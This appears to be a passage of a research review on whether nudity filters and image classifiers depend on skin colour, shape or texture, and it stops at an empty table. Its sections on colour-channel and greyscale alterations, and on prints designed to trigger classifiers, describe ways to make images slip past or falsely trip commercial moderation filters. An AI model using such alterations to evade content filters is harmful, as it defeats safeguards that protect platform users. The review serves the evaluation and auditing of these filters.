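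The same network design can learn to rely mainly on shape instead of texture if the training pictures change. The researchers repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on those pictures went by shape 81% of the time.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged both the experiment and its conclusion. They found three faults in the design:

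- The "texture" that style transfer carried over also included colour and pieces of outline, so a network that followed it might have been responding to any of them.
- Style transfer painted the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the texture category more of the picture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

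Burgert and colleagues' more basic objection was that testing a network on conflicting cues shows which cue it follows, but not how much it relies on either one in an ordinary picture. They therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

To remove the overall outline of an object ("global shape"), they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shapes of the parts ("local shape"). For texture they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. For colour they converted the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories under these conditions. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures:

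| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3, a small network for phones | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence considerably. CLIP's results were closest to those of people.

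Shuffling removes shape, but it also fills the picture with artificial edges. To check the effect of these edges, the researchers drew the grid lines from the shuffled pictures onto intact ones. With a 4 by 4 grid, the basic ResNet50 scored 81% with the lines alone and 55% after shuffling. With an 8 by 8 grid, the scores were 54% and 7%. The lines alone lower the score, and shuffling the pieces lowers it much further.

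Removing colour reduced accuracy less than any other change did for every network in the table. In a separate test on several photo collections, the researchers removed both shape and texture, leaving only colour, and accuracy almost disappeared.

Some categories differed from these averages. Of the full set of 1,000 ImageNet categories, 94.2% depended more on local shape than on colour. The categories with unusually strong reliance on colour included "tank suit", a one-piece swimsuit. They also included ladles and coffee pots, so the swimsuit result may not be due to skin next to fabric.

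The results changed when Burgert and colleagues moved from ordinary photographs to medical and satellite images. They used the same ResNet50 design throughout, with separate training for each collection. Because the collections had different numbers of categories, they corrected for guessing:

relative accuracy = (A_changed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

With two equally common categories, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a network's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, its relative accuracy is 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5, so it has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

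Networks for ordinary photographs again depended mostly on local shape. The satellite networks depended more on texture, which makes sense for categories such as farmland, and they also lost accuracy without colour. The medical networks relied most on colour. Converting images to greyscale substantially reduced their accuracy on most collections, including images of blood cells and stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey.

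Among networks for ordinary photographs, those trained from scratch were more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture than those pretrained on ImageNet.

### Replies in 2026

A drop in accuracy can mean that a network relies heavily on the altered feature, or that the alteration destroyed a lot of information in the picture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that the 2025 experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Shuffling 36 pieces of a picture may destroy more information than smoothing its surfaces.

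They therefore measured the damage without using the networks under test. A fixed set of formulas turned each picture into a list of numbers. The researchers then calculated J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them, which is high when the categories are easy to separate. Their damage index is

SDI = 1 − J_changed / J_original.

An index of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before, and 0.5 means that J has halved.

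Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with blur and shape with a rubber-sheet distortion, and compared the two at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from the distortion. This suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the 2025 ranking.

But blur also weakens outlines. On a measure of how well edges survive, where an untouched picture scores 1, their blur scored 0.57. The bilateral filter scored 0.86 in the 2025 experiment, which is why Burgert's group preferred it. Some of the accuracy lost to blur may therefore be due to lost shape. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the changes, networks and pictures they used.

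*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the scoring of the 2018 experiment. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The experiment also accepted only 16 answers. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet category, they recognised the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, so the 2018 percentages come from pictures that the networks mostly failed to recognise.

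Kim, Lee and colleagues built a replacement that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. Convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The two percentages cover different categories, chosen because they are easy to recognise by either shape or texture, so they don't show which cue matters more in an ordinary photograph. The researchers also criticise Burgert's group for not fully accounting for fine texture.

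Researchers still disagree about shape and texture, but the findings on colour have held up better. Jiang and colleagues found that converting pictures to greyscale reduced accuracy less than blurring or distorting them did, in all ten networks tested. On greyscale pictures, the five convolutional networks kept an average of 91.5% of their accuracy. The five vision transformers, a newer design that compares all parts of a picture with one another, kept 96.1%. However, they did not adjust the changes so that each damaged the pictures equally. Greyscale may have had little effect because it removes little information about which object is in the picture.

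### What carries over to nudity filters

Colour is a poor guide to most ImageNet categories. Cars come in many colours, and a clock is still recognisable in a grey photograph. Colour is a better guide to nudity, which Jones and Rehg detected successfully using little more than colour. In that respect, a nudity filter may resemble the medical networks more than a network that recognises clocks. This is only an analogy, since none of these experiments tested a nudity classifier.

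A network is also more likely to learn a shortcut when it has only two categories to separate. Sorting pictures into 1,000 categories requires many features, and skin hue would help with few of those categories, whereas a network that only has to separate nude from clothed can classify most pictures correctly using one feature.

Training can make a network rely more or less on colour and texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), as Burgert and colleagues summarise it, traced texture bias mainly to the training objective and to augmentation, which means altering training pictures at random. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), a model that controls a robot from camera images failed almost every task when the images were grey. A version trained with augmentation to handle changes in lighting succeeded about 90% of the time on one set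 of tasks, whether or not the images had colour, but it tended to ignore colour even when a task depended on it.

Two nudity classifiers with the same design could differ just as much. Leu and colleagues tested one built on InceptionV3. Jiang and colleagues found that an InceptionV3 trained on ImageNet kept 90.4% of its accuracy on greyscale images. That figure may not hold for the nudity classifier, because training on nude and clothed pictures changes what the network responds to and could make colour more important.

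Filters that use CLIP do not change its embeddings, so findings about CLIP apply to them more directly. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compared the embeddings of pictures with those of their greyscale copies. The average cosine similarity was about 0.90 for AI-generated pictures and 0.89 for human-made ones, which the paper takes as a sign that colour plays a limited part in CLIP.

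But that shift is not necessarily small for a filter. A similarity of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If a picture's embedding has a similarity of 0.20 to one of the Stable Diffusion checker's concepts, rotating it by 26 degrees could change that similarity to anything between −0.25 and 0.61, depending on the direction. The checker's decision can depend on a difference of 0.01. The average shows how far the embedding moves when colour is removed, but not whether it moves towards a forbidden concept, which is what affects the filter's decision.

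Greyscale tests also show whether a network needs colour to recognise something, but not whether colour alone is enough. A nudity classifier could recognise a grey nude from its body parts and still flag a colour photograph of a sand dune, because either body parts or skin-like colour might push the score over the threshold. Researchers who apply feature suppression to nudity filters therefore still need to test them on skin-coloured objects.

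## What trained nudity classifiers respond to when inspected

Researchers can also inspect a nudity classifier directly by tracing what raises its score. The two most detailed public inspections date from 2016. Ryan Compton examined an early model from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, and Gabriel Goh examined open_nsfw, a free model from Yahoo. Both were convolutional networks.

### Scoring one part of a picture at a time

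In Clarifai's *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity*, Compton started with a photograph of Lena Söderberg, a Playboy model whose picture engineers had long used to test image software. He moved a 64-by-64-pixel window across it in steps of 3 pixels and had the classifier score each crop as a whole picture. For each pixel, he averaged the scores of all the crops that contained it, which was roughly 450 crops for most pixels, and drew the averages as a heat map.

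Crops filled with skin tended to score as NSFW, so large areas of the body came out red. The classifier could apparently give a high score without detecting genitals or nipples. This is the finding in the two studies that comes closest to what the critics suspect.

The high scores for crops of bare skin do not show that the classifier responds to hue in particular, because the crops also have skin's smooth texture and show real exposed skin. Compton reported no scores for crops of sand, or for the same skin in greyscale, which could have separated these possibilities. The crops were also unlike the pictures a classifier normally receives. In the training set, a picture that showed skin from edge to edge was probably a pornographic close-up, so a high score may have been reasonable.

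Compton's second test, occlusion, came from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded how the network's output changed, to find out whether the network responded to an object or just its surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, for example, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply.

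Compton covered parts of the photograph in the same way and mapped 1 minus the average NSFW score. For example, if a nude photograph scores 0.95 and covering the torso lowers the score to 0.40, the map shows 0.60 at the torso. If covering the wall behind lowers the score only to 0.94, the map shows 0.06 there.

A high score for a crop means that the patch alone is enough for a high score, while a large drop after covering the patch means that the rest of the picture is not enough. The two maps can differ, for example when a photograph shows two bare breasts. Each would score highly as a crop, but covering one may hardly change the picture's score because the other is still visible.

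Both tests need only the classifier's scores, so outsiders can run them on a commercial filter, and Compton published code for doing so. The tests take many queries, about 22,500 for a 512-by-512-pixel picture at steps of 3 pixels. The maps are also blurry, so Compton turned to a method that uses the network's internal values.

### Red lips and navels

That method was the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus had used to trace a response inside a network back to the pixels. Many convolutional networks shrink a picture by keeping only the largest value in each small block, and the deconvnet reverses this. The researcher runs a picture through the network, chooses one strong response in an upper layer and sets the others in that layer to zero. The deconvnet then returns each value to the position the largest value came from, sets negative values to zero and applies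 the layer's filters, which are grids of numbers, in flipped form. It repeats these steps layer by layer down to the pixels, producing an image that resembles the part of the picture that caused the response.

Compton treated the results as directions for making a photograph look more like pornography. For "Barbara", another standard test photograph, the direction was to redden the woman's lips. From this and similar pictures, including one of Ursula Andress in the film *Dr. No*, he concluded that the model had learned to associate red lips and navels with NSFW content. He thought the harmless training pictures probably contained too few of either, and his remedy was to improve the training data. On explicit pornography, the deconvnet picked out genitals, nipples and buttocks, so the model seemed to use legitimate evidence as well.

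Clarifai's test set of 428,271 images had not revealed the problem. Compton wrote that the usual accuracy measures would never have revealed it, because the test images had the same gaps as the training images.

A classifier that relies on red lips or navels is not relying on skin hue. Red lipstick is a colour cue, but a classifier that uses it would not flag a skin-coloured sand dune. A navel is a shape that is visible when the stomach is bare, so a classifier that relies on it would wrongly flag bikini photographs because they show exposed skin.

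Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that a deconvnet partly reconstructs the input picture regardless of the network's output. For a photograph of a tabby cat, they traced back from the network's top category and then from randomly chosen others, and got almost the same results. A deconvnet picture of a nipple may therefore show little more than that the photograph contained one. Red lips could similarly stand out because they have strong colour and clear edges. Compton reported no comparison with the model's "SFW" output, which would have helped to rule this out.

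A strong response inside a network may also have little effect on the network's output. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest feature in an upper layer responded to the text on a car, but the classifier's output depended most on a wheel. Recolouring the lips and scoring the photograph again would have tested Compton's conclusion more directly.

### Pictures made to raise or lower a score

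Yahoo released open_nsfw on 30 September 2016. According to The Register (2016), Yahoo's engineers knew of no other open-source model for identifying NSFW images. Yahoo's description, quoted in Active Archives' *NSFW “dreams”*, limits the model to pornographic images and excludes sketches and cartoons.

Goh (2016), in *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, generated new pictures instead of analysing existing ones. He used a method from Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, which joins the classifier to an image generator. The generator G turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into a picture. A search then looks for the code that maximises

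Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where Φ is the classifier output under study and the second term, with a small weight λ, discourages extreme codes. At each step, the program calculates how to change the code to raise the output and changes it slightly. The classifier and the generator stay the same throughout. Without a generator, such searches tend to end in meaningless patterns that happen to score highly.

The generator could add details that the classifier has not learned. To test for this, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on photographs with swapped colour channels, photographs cut into quarters and rearranged, and blurred photographs. The synthesised pictures had the same wrong colours, broken objects or missing detail, so the method can reveal colours that a network has learned. The method worked less well on residual networks, which include open_nsfw.

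When Goh searched for pictures that the classifier scored high, he got clearly pornographic ones. Searching for low scores gave him hills, streams and other pleasant scenery, even though random abstract pictures from the generator already scored low. He suspected that the harmless training pictures had contained a lot of scenery.

The score combines two outputs, n for NSFW and s for SFW:

score = eⁿ / (eⁿ + eˢ).

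The score depends only on the difference between n and s. With invented values of n = 3 and s = 0, an image of a nude person scores 0.95. If a landscape behind the same person raises s to 4, the score falls to 0.27 and the filter may miss the nudity. Scenery would then be a proxy for harmlessness. Goh considered that proxy a fair rule of thumb, since little pornography has such a background.

He then added a second network, which recognises types of places, and searched for pictures that both networks would score highly. In these "NSFW" pictures, rocks, water or buildings formed sexual shapes that were sometimes hard to notice at first. He showed them below a row of "SFW" pictures of the same scene, with five pictures in each row:

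| Scene | Scores of "SFW" pictures | Scores of "NSFW" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.007 to 0.04 | all 1 |
| Canyon | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Concert | 0.0003 to 0.006 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Coral reef | 0.003 to 0.01 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Desert | 0.06 to 0.9 | all 1 |
| Museum | 0.01 to 0.03 | all 1 |
| Tower | 0.0007 to 0.4 | all 1 |
| Volcano | 0.004 to 0.05 | 0.5 to 1 |

The five desert pictures in the "SFW" column scored 0.06, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while only two of the 35 other pictures, both towers, scored above 0.05. This is consistent with open_nsfw responding to the colour and smooth texture of sand.

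How much this result means depends on how Goh made the "SFW" rows, which he does not explain in words. He may have searched only for pictures that the place network classified as deserts. In that case, the other network scored them as pornographic without his trying to produce that result. If he also tried to lower the NSFW score, the result is more striking, because the search failed to find deserts with low NSFW scores.

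Colour alone does not explain the pattern well. Beaches also have sand, and canyons are often reddish brown, yet neither scored above 0.04. Dunes are smooth and curved, unlike canyons, and water may have raised the SFW output for beaches. The tower's score of 0.4 suggests that shape can raise the score without any sand.

Five pictures are also very few. Three of the five deserts scored 0.5 or more, but even if they were a random sample, the true share for such pictures could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was not random, because Goh chose favourites to show, and all five came from one generator, which tends to produce particular colours and textures. Scores for a few hundred ordinary photographs of deserts would be much better evidence.

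Artists later used similar methods against commercial filters. Bailey (2018), in *AI Artists Expose “Kinks” In Algorithmic Censorship*, described abstract ink prints that Tom White had designed to produce strong responses from classifiers. Amazon's detector scored one of them, *Mustard Dream*, at 92.4% for "explicit nudity", and Tumblr flagged it as adult content. The prints look innocuous to people, so these filters can flag an image that contains no realistic body. Because White designed the prints to trigger classifiers, they don't show how often ordinary pictures fool these filters.

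Yahoo no longer develops open_nsfw, but *Open-NSFW 2* provides a version for current software, so Goh's questions still matter to anyone who uses it.

### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected the classifier's score. If it highlights a bare stomach, the classifier may have responded to the hue of the skin, its smoothness, the navel or the outline of the waist, since all of these are in the same place.

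*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) applied three heat map methods to two face classifiers, one for big noses and one for pointy noses. All three methods highlighted the nose for both classifiers, although the classifiers tended to give opposite answers. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), a hair colour classifier had learned to use gender as a shortcut, but its heat maps highlighted features such as the forehead and eyes, which did not reveal this. The heat maps centred on women's faces that Leu and colleagues obtained from nudity classifiers are ambiguous in the same way, because they show where the classifiers responded but not which property of the face they used.

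Heat maps are better at revealing a shortcut when it is a separate object in a known place. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a test of a network trained on pictures with a marker in one corner. The network was right on 98% of marked pictures and 63% of clean ones. Grad-CAM, a common heat map method, peaked in that corner for every marked picture, but also for 92% of the clean ones. Skin hue is harder to detect this way because it covers the whole body.

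Heat maps can also draw people's attention away from colour. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants tried to work out which features a classifier was using. Those who saw heat maps mentioned legs, tails and bellies more often, and colour and background less often, than those who did not. Someone who inspects a nudity filter with heat maps might therefore conclude that it recognises body parts when it is responding to skin colour.

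### Inspecting newer filters

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an inspection of whether a nudity filter based on CLIP or a vision-language model relies on skin colour. Suitable methods exist, but researchers have used them on other tasks.

*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) breaks CLIP embeddings down into concepts and gives each one the name whose text embedding is closest. It then calculates how much each concept contributes to a simple classifier for blonde hair. The same method could show whether concepts such as "beige" or "sand" add to a nudity classifier's score. The calculation would need some changes for LAION's small network, which has three layers.

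*D-Scope* (2026) looks for a feature related to nudity inside an image generator. Its test set includes 40 pictures meant to be confusing, with swimwear, sports clothing, close-ups of faces and bare limbs. These controls can help separate nudity from exposed skin, but not from skin hue.

The reasons a vision-language model gives for its verdict may be wrong. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked the written explanations of models that judged whether combinations of images and text were harmful. When one model reasoned only in words before answering, 19% to 27% of its visual claims, depending on the dataset, had no support in the image. On one dataset, a larger model with image tools raised accuracy from 60.5% to 75.4%, but the share of supported claims fell from 69.1% to 66.0%. A filter that gives "exposed breast" as its reason may therefore have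 flagged the picture for something else.

For *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of safe and unsafe images. The images in each pair differed only in one small region, such as a traffic light that was red in one version. The researchers copied a model's internal values from its run on the safe image into its run on the unsafe one and measured how much the verdict changed. This can show where in the model the changed detail affects the verdict.

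Three models wrongly judged an unsafe image safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, the model still answered a direct question about the changed detail correctly. A model can evidently detect something without using it in its verdict, so asking a filter whether it sees bare skin would not reveal whether the skin affected its decision. The same copying method could work on pairs of photographs that differ only in skin hue.

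## Tests that change the picture and hold the rest constant

Pairs of pictures that differ in one feature are also useful to people who can't look inside a classifier. Suppose an auditor changes only the hue of the skin in a photograph and has the classifier score both versions. The effect of the change is

effect = s(edited picture) − s(original picture),

where s is the classifier's score. If an invented photograph of a nude man scores 0.92, and 0.90 after his skin turns green, hue contributed almost nothing. If a photograph of a dune drops from 0.75 to 0.15 when the sand turns green, its colour was the main reason for the false alarm.

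Comparing different photographs gives weaker evidence than comparing a photograph with an edited copy of itself. Beach and office pictures differ in clothing, pose and lighting as well as in bare skin, and any of these could explain a gap in scores. Clothing, pose and lighting stay the same in an edited pair, so they can't explain a gap there. Burgert and colleagues used the same logic when they removed one feature at a time from pictures of everyday objects.

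But an edit can change a classifier's score even if it leaves skin colour alone. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports testing NudeNet on generated images with increasing random noise. NudeNet's confidence fell from 0.77 on the clean images to 0.51 and then 0.25, although the noise left the bodies and their average colour roughly unchanged. A lower score after a hue change is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on hue until the auditor has compared it with the effect of an edit that leaves hue alone.

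### One man and a bra

*'There Is No Standard'* (The Guardian, 2023), by the AI entrepreneur Gianluca Mauro and the reporter Hilke Schellmann, investigated the image classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell to other companies. Mauro acted as the test subject. Microsoft's classifier gave a picture of him in long trousers with a bare chest a score below 22% for "raciness", meaning how sexually suggestive a picture is. The score was 97% when he wore a bra and 99% when the bra was held next to him.

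The bra covered part of his chest, so less skin was exposed, but the score rose by more than 75 points. His skin tone and the hue of his skin did not change. None of the three meanings of skin colour can therefore explain the rise, and the bra is the remaining explanation. The bra may have become a proxy cue because the training pictures labelled as racy included a lot of lingerie.

Whether the 97% score was a mistake depends on Microsoft's policy, because raciness is a broader category than nudity and a company could reasonably count anyone in underwear as racy. The 99% score for a bra that nobody was wearing is harder to defend.

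This was a small journalistic test of one man and one company's product as it stood in January 2023, the date given in *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm*, a Global Investigative Journalism Network article for reporters. In that article, Schellmann recommends running rival classifiers on the same material and comparing the results, but The Guardian published only Microsoft's scores for the self-portraits. It also didn't say whether Mauro repeated the pictures, so small differences, such as the one between 97% and 99%, can't be distinguished from noise, but a jump from 22% to 97% is unlikely to be noise.

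Mauro and Schellmann also compared a photograph of two women in underwear with one of two men in underwear. Microsoft's classifier scored the women 96% for raciness and the men 14%. Men in underwear usually have bare chests and so show more skin, which makes the amount of skin an unlikely explanation for the gap. But these were different people in different photographs, and the women were probably wearing bras. Since a bra raised Mauro's own score by more than 75 points, some of the 82-point gap may come from the underwear rather than the women's bodies. Comparing a man and a woman in the same bra and pose would have separated the effect of the underwear from that of the body.

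On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the picture of the women got eight views in an hour and the picture of the men got 655. The difference is consistent with LinkedIn limiting the reach of pictures with high raciness scores, but two posts can't establish that. LinkedIn said only that it combines automated techniques, human reviewers and reports from members. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that initial results did not suggest a disproportionately high rate of false positives for women. Readers can't check her statement against the journalists' data, because the journalists tested hundreds of photographs but published only scores for individual examples, with no error rates.

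One of those examples, a photograph of a pregnant belly, fits reliance on exposed skin better than the self-portrait does because it shows a large area of smooth, bare skin. Microsoft's classifier was 90% confident that the photograph was sexually suggestive, and Google's rated it "very likely" to be racy. But without an altered version of the same photograph to compare, the scores could equally be due to the navel, the pose or the fact that the subject was a woman.

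### Printed bodies and manga

Some forensic tools use AI to sort data for investigators into categories such as drugs, weapons and nudity. In *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics*, Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2024) raise the concern that these tools may not withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Unusual pictures can also help show what such a tool responds to.

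Clothes printed with nude bodies, such as a T-shirt showing a naked torso, would make a useful test because they put skin hue and the shape of a naked body on a person who is dressed. A tool that measured how much of the wearer was bare should let the picture through, whereas a pixel counter of the 1996 type should treat the print as skin. A tool that recognises breasts might also flag the picture, so a false alarm would not show whether colour or shape caused it. Most manga is black ink on white paper, so it comes closer to the opposite case, in which a character is naked but has no skin hue.

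But a manga page differs from a photograph in outline, shading, layout and colour, so a tool that misses the nudity in it may not be relying on colour. Testing the tool on altered versions of the same picture would give better evidence.

A test on a few dozen pictures would also leave a wide margin of error. If a tool flagged 40 of 50 printed T-shirts, for example, its true rate for such pictures could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

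### Nudes in paint and in line

Art provides a natural version of the same experiment. A painted nude usually shows bare skin in roughly normal colours but lacks a photograph's fine texture. A pencil sketch of the same body also lacks the colour.

Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, ran three classifiers on 3,173 works that the online collection WikiArt tags as nudes and on 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The classifiers were an earlier NudeNet model, which scores the whole picture, unlike the body-part detector; OpenNSFW 2, the updated version of Yahoo's model; and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble.

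| Classifier | Pornographic images flagged | Art nudes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 95.8% | 8.0% |
| OpenNSFW 2 | 94.7% | 35.8% |
| Private Detector | 72.2% | 7.4% |

If a large area of skin hue were enough to trigger NudeNet, it should have flagged far more than 8% of the art. This inference is not conclusive, because old varnish and unusual pigments can shift painted skin outside the range of hues that skin has in photographs, some of the works may be drawings, and the figures in others may be small. Pornography is also more explicit than most art, which explains part of the gap between the columns.

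OpenNSFW 2 flagged 50.8% of the female nudes made before 1800 and 20.6% of those made since 2000. Older painters mostly aimed at lifelike bodies, with natural colour and careful shading, while many recent artists don't, so hue and realism change together and either could explain the drop. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, whose nudes are realistic, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, known for nudes in warm colours with flattened, elongated bodies. Riccio and colleagues take the difference as evidence that style affects censorship. It may also mean that the classifiers depend more on lifelike form than on warm colour, though a comparison of two painters is weak evidence.

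Other researchers changed the style of pictures while keeping their content. For *UnsafeBench* (2024), a collection of labelled images for testing safety classifiers, they took realistic sexual and violent photographs that classifiers had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and also rearranged it into grids. After people removed any version whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The share of images that NudeNet, LAION's classifier and a third model, Q16, classified correctly generally fell as the style became stronger.

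This is a better design than comparing Reddit with WikiArt because each painting has a matching photograph. But repainting changes texture, edges and probably colour together, and the set was tiny and mixed nudity with violence. The result is therefore evidence that realism affects these classifiers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hue.

Line drawings remove hue more thoroughly. In *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues tested vision-language models on photographs, cartoons and sketches. They asked the general-purpose models to choose one word from a list: "nude", "porn", "naked", "sex" or "normal". OpenAI's moderation model needs no prompt and returns its own categories. They asked Meta's Llama Guard 3, also made for moderation, only to describe the image. The photographs came from a set of 400 nude and 400 normal pictures, the cartoons from 400 pornographic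 and 500 normal ones, and the sketches from 500 pornographic and 500 normal ones.

| Model | Nude photographs missed | Pornographic cartoons missed | Pornographic sketches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 6.75% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.25% | 1.25% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 4.25% | 1.25% | 19.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 16.75% | 2.75% | 20.6% |
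| OpenAI moderation model | 33% | 7% | 32.6% |

Five of the seven models either missed at most about 10% to 12% of the sketches or missed about as many sketches as photographs, so none of these five can depend on skin hue the way the 1996 detector did. False alarms on normal sketches were also rare, with the highest rate being 5.2%, for Llama 3.2 Vision.

Every model missed more sketches than cartoons, often by a wide margin. AlDahoul and colleagues note that the cartoons have various skin colours, so a model that uses colour would be expected to miss fewer of them. But sketches also have less shading and detail than cartoons, and could be harder for that reason alone. In older results that AlDahoul and colleagues quote, Amazon's conventional classifier was more accurate on the sketches (93%) than on the photographs of real skin (84%), and most accurate on the cartoons (97%).

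The photographs were probably harder to classify because they included naked people standing in supermarkets and snowy landscapes, sometimes small in the frame, whereas the drawings were pornographic. OpenAI's moderation model missed 33% of those photographs but only 8.8% of the pornographic images in a 2026 test. Since its miss rate differed that much between two sets of realistic pictures, little can be concluded from the gap between photographs and drawings. The percentages are also out of date, because newer models have replaced most of those in the table.

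### Greyscale and swapped colour channels

The cleanest way to remove hue is to convert the picture to greyscale. A rule based only on colour fails on greyscale pictures, as the survey in *A Mid-level Video Representation based on Binary Descriptors* pointed out, and so would a trained network that had learned only that rule.

Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three commercial services in *Old Tricks, New Models*. The study is mainly about how easy it is to get altered pictures past moderation, but two of the alterations also measure dependence on colour. One converts the picture to greyscale, and the other reorders the red, green and blue values of every pixel. If red and blue are swapped, for example, a light brown skin pixel of red 200, green 140 and blue 110 becomes 110, 140 and 200, which is blue. The reordered picture keeps its shapes and textures and is still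 in colour, but nobody in it has a natural skin colour.

The researchers sent each service the same 1,000 pornographic images from LSPD, the dataset that Akyon and Temizel also used. They then altered the images that the service had flagged and counted how many it no longer flagged. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Service | Flagged in the original colours | No longer flagged in greyscale | No longer flagged with channels reordered |
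|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 17 (1.8%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Google SafeSearch | 985 | 11 (1.1%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| OpenAI moderation model | 912 | 38 (4.2%) | 12 (1.3%) |

These effects are small. With all skin hue removed, each service still flagged at least 95% of the pornographic images it had flagged in colour. This is the most direct evidence so far that modern filters don't need skin hue to detect explicit nudity.

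Hue also does not easily explain the difference between the two columns. Both edits remove skin hue, so a filter that depended on it should lose about as many pictures from either. OpenAI's model lost three times as many in greyscale as with reordered channels, perhaps because its confidence is lower on black-and-white photographs in general. Amazon's classifier lost more with reordered channels.

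However, some of the study's choices could hide a larger effect of colour. Alecci and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any moderation label, so a picture could drop from a label for explicit nudity to a milder one and still count as unchanged. They also recorded only decisions, not scores. Pornography tends to score far above the threshold, so a change of hue could take 0.3 off a score of 0.99 without altering the verdict. The same loss could change the verdict for a picture near the threshold.

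Colour made more difference on a more varied set of images. The researchers gave OpenAI's model 3,010 images from UnsafeBench's sexual, violent and self-harm categories. Of the 704 it flagged, about 115 (16.3%) were no longer flagged in greyscale and about 119 (16.9%) with reordered channels. The two edits had nearly the same effect, which would be expected if the model was using the original hues. But the paper doesn't report these results separately for sexual images, so some of the change could come from violent images, where blood no longer looks like blood when it is grey or blue.

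Stronger alterations changed many more decisions, but they also disturbed brightness or fine detail, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of colour alone.

The larger gap is that the LSPD test used only pornography. Alecci and colleagues counted pictures that went from flagged to unflagged, but not those that went the other way. They didn't test harmless pictures of beaches or swimmers to see whether removing skin hue reduces false alarms, so a filter could pass this greyscale test and still flag sand. They also didn't group the people in the pictures by skin tone.

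### The missing audit

A simple test would run nudity filters on colour, greyscale and hue-shifted versions of the same images, including harmless pictures and a range of skin tones. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

An auditor would need four kinds of picture: nude people, people in swimwear or underwear, fully dressed people, and skin-coloured scenes without people, such as dunes and planks. Annotators would label each person's skin tone. The auditor could use software to measure the skin exposure ratio that Abdel Magid and colleagues used, and check whether people in different skin tone groups showed similar amounts of skin. Without that check, a difference in the classifier's results between the groups could come from clothing.

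The classifier would then score each picture in five versions:

- in its original colours;
- in greyscale;
- with the hue of the skin (or of the sand or wood) shifted, but with its brightness and texture unchanged;
- with the hue of the background shifted by the same amount;
- with a small change that leaves hue alone, such as light noise, as a control.

Emon's rule places skin hues between 0 and 50 degrees on an ordinary colour wheel. A shift of 180 degrees moves them to between 180 and 230 degrees, which run from cyan to blue, well outside the range of human skin.

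The results would distinguish between explanations that earlier kinds of evidence leave tangled together:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
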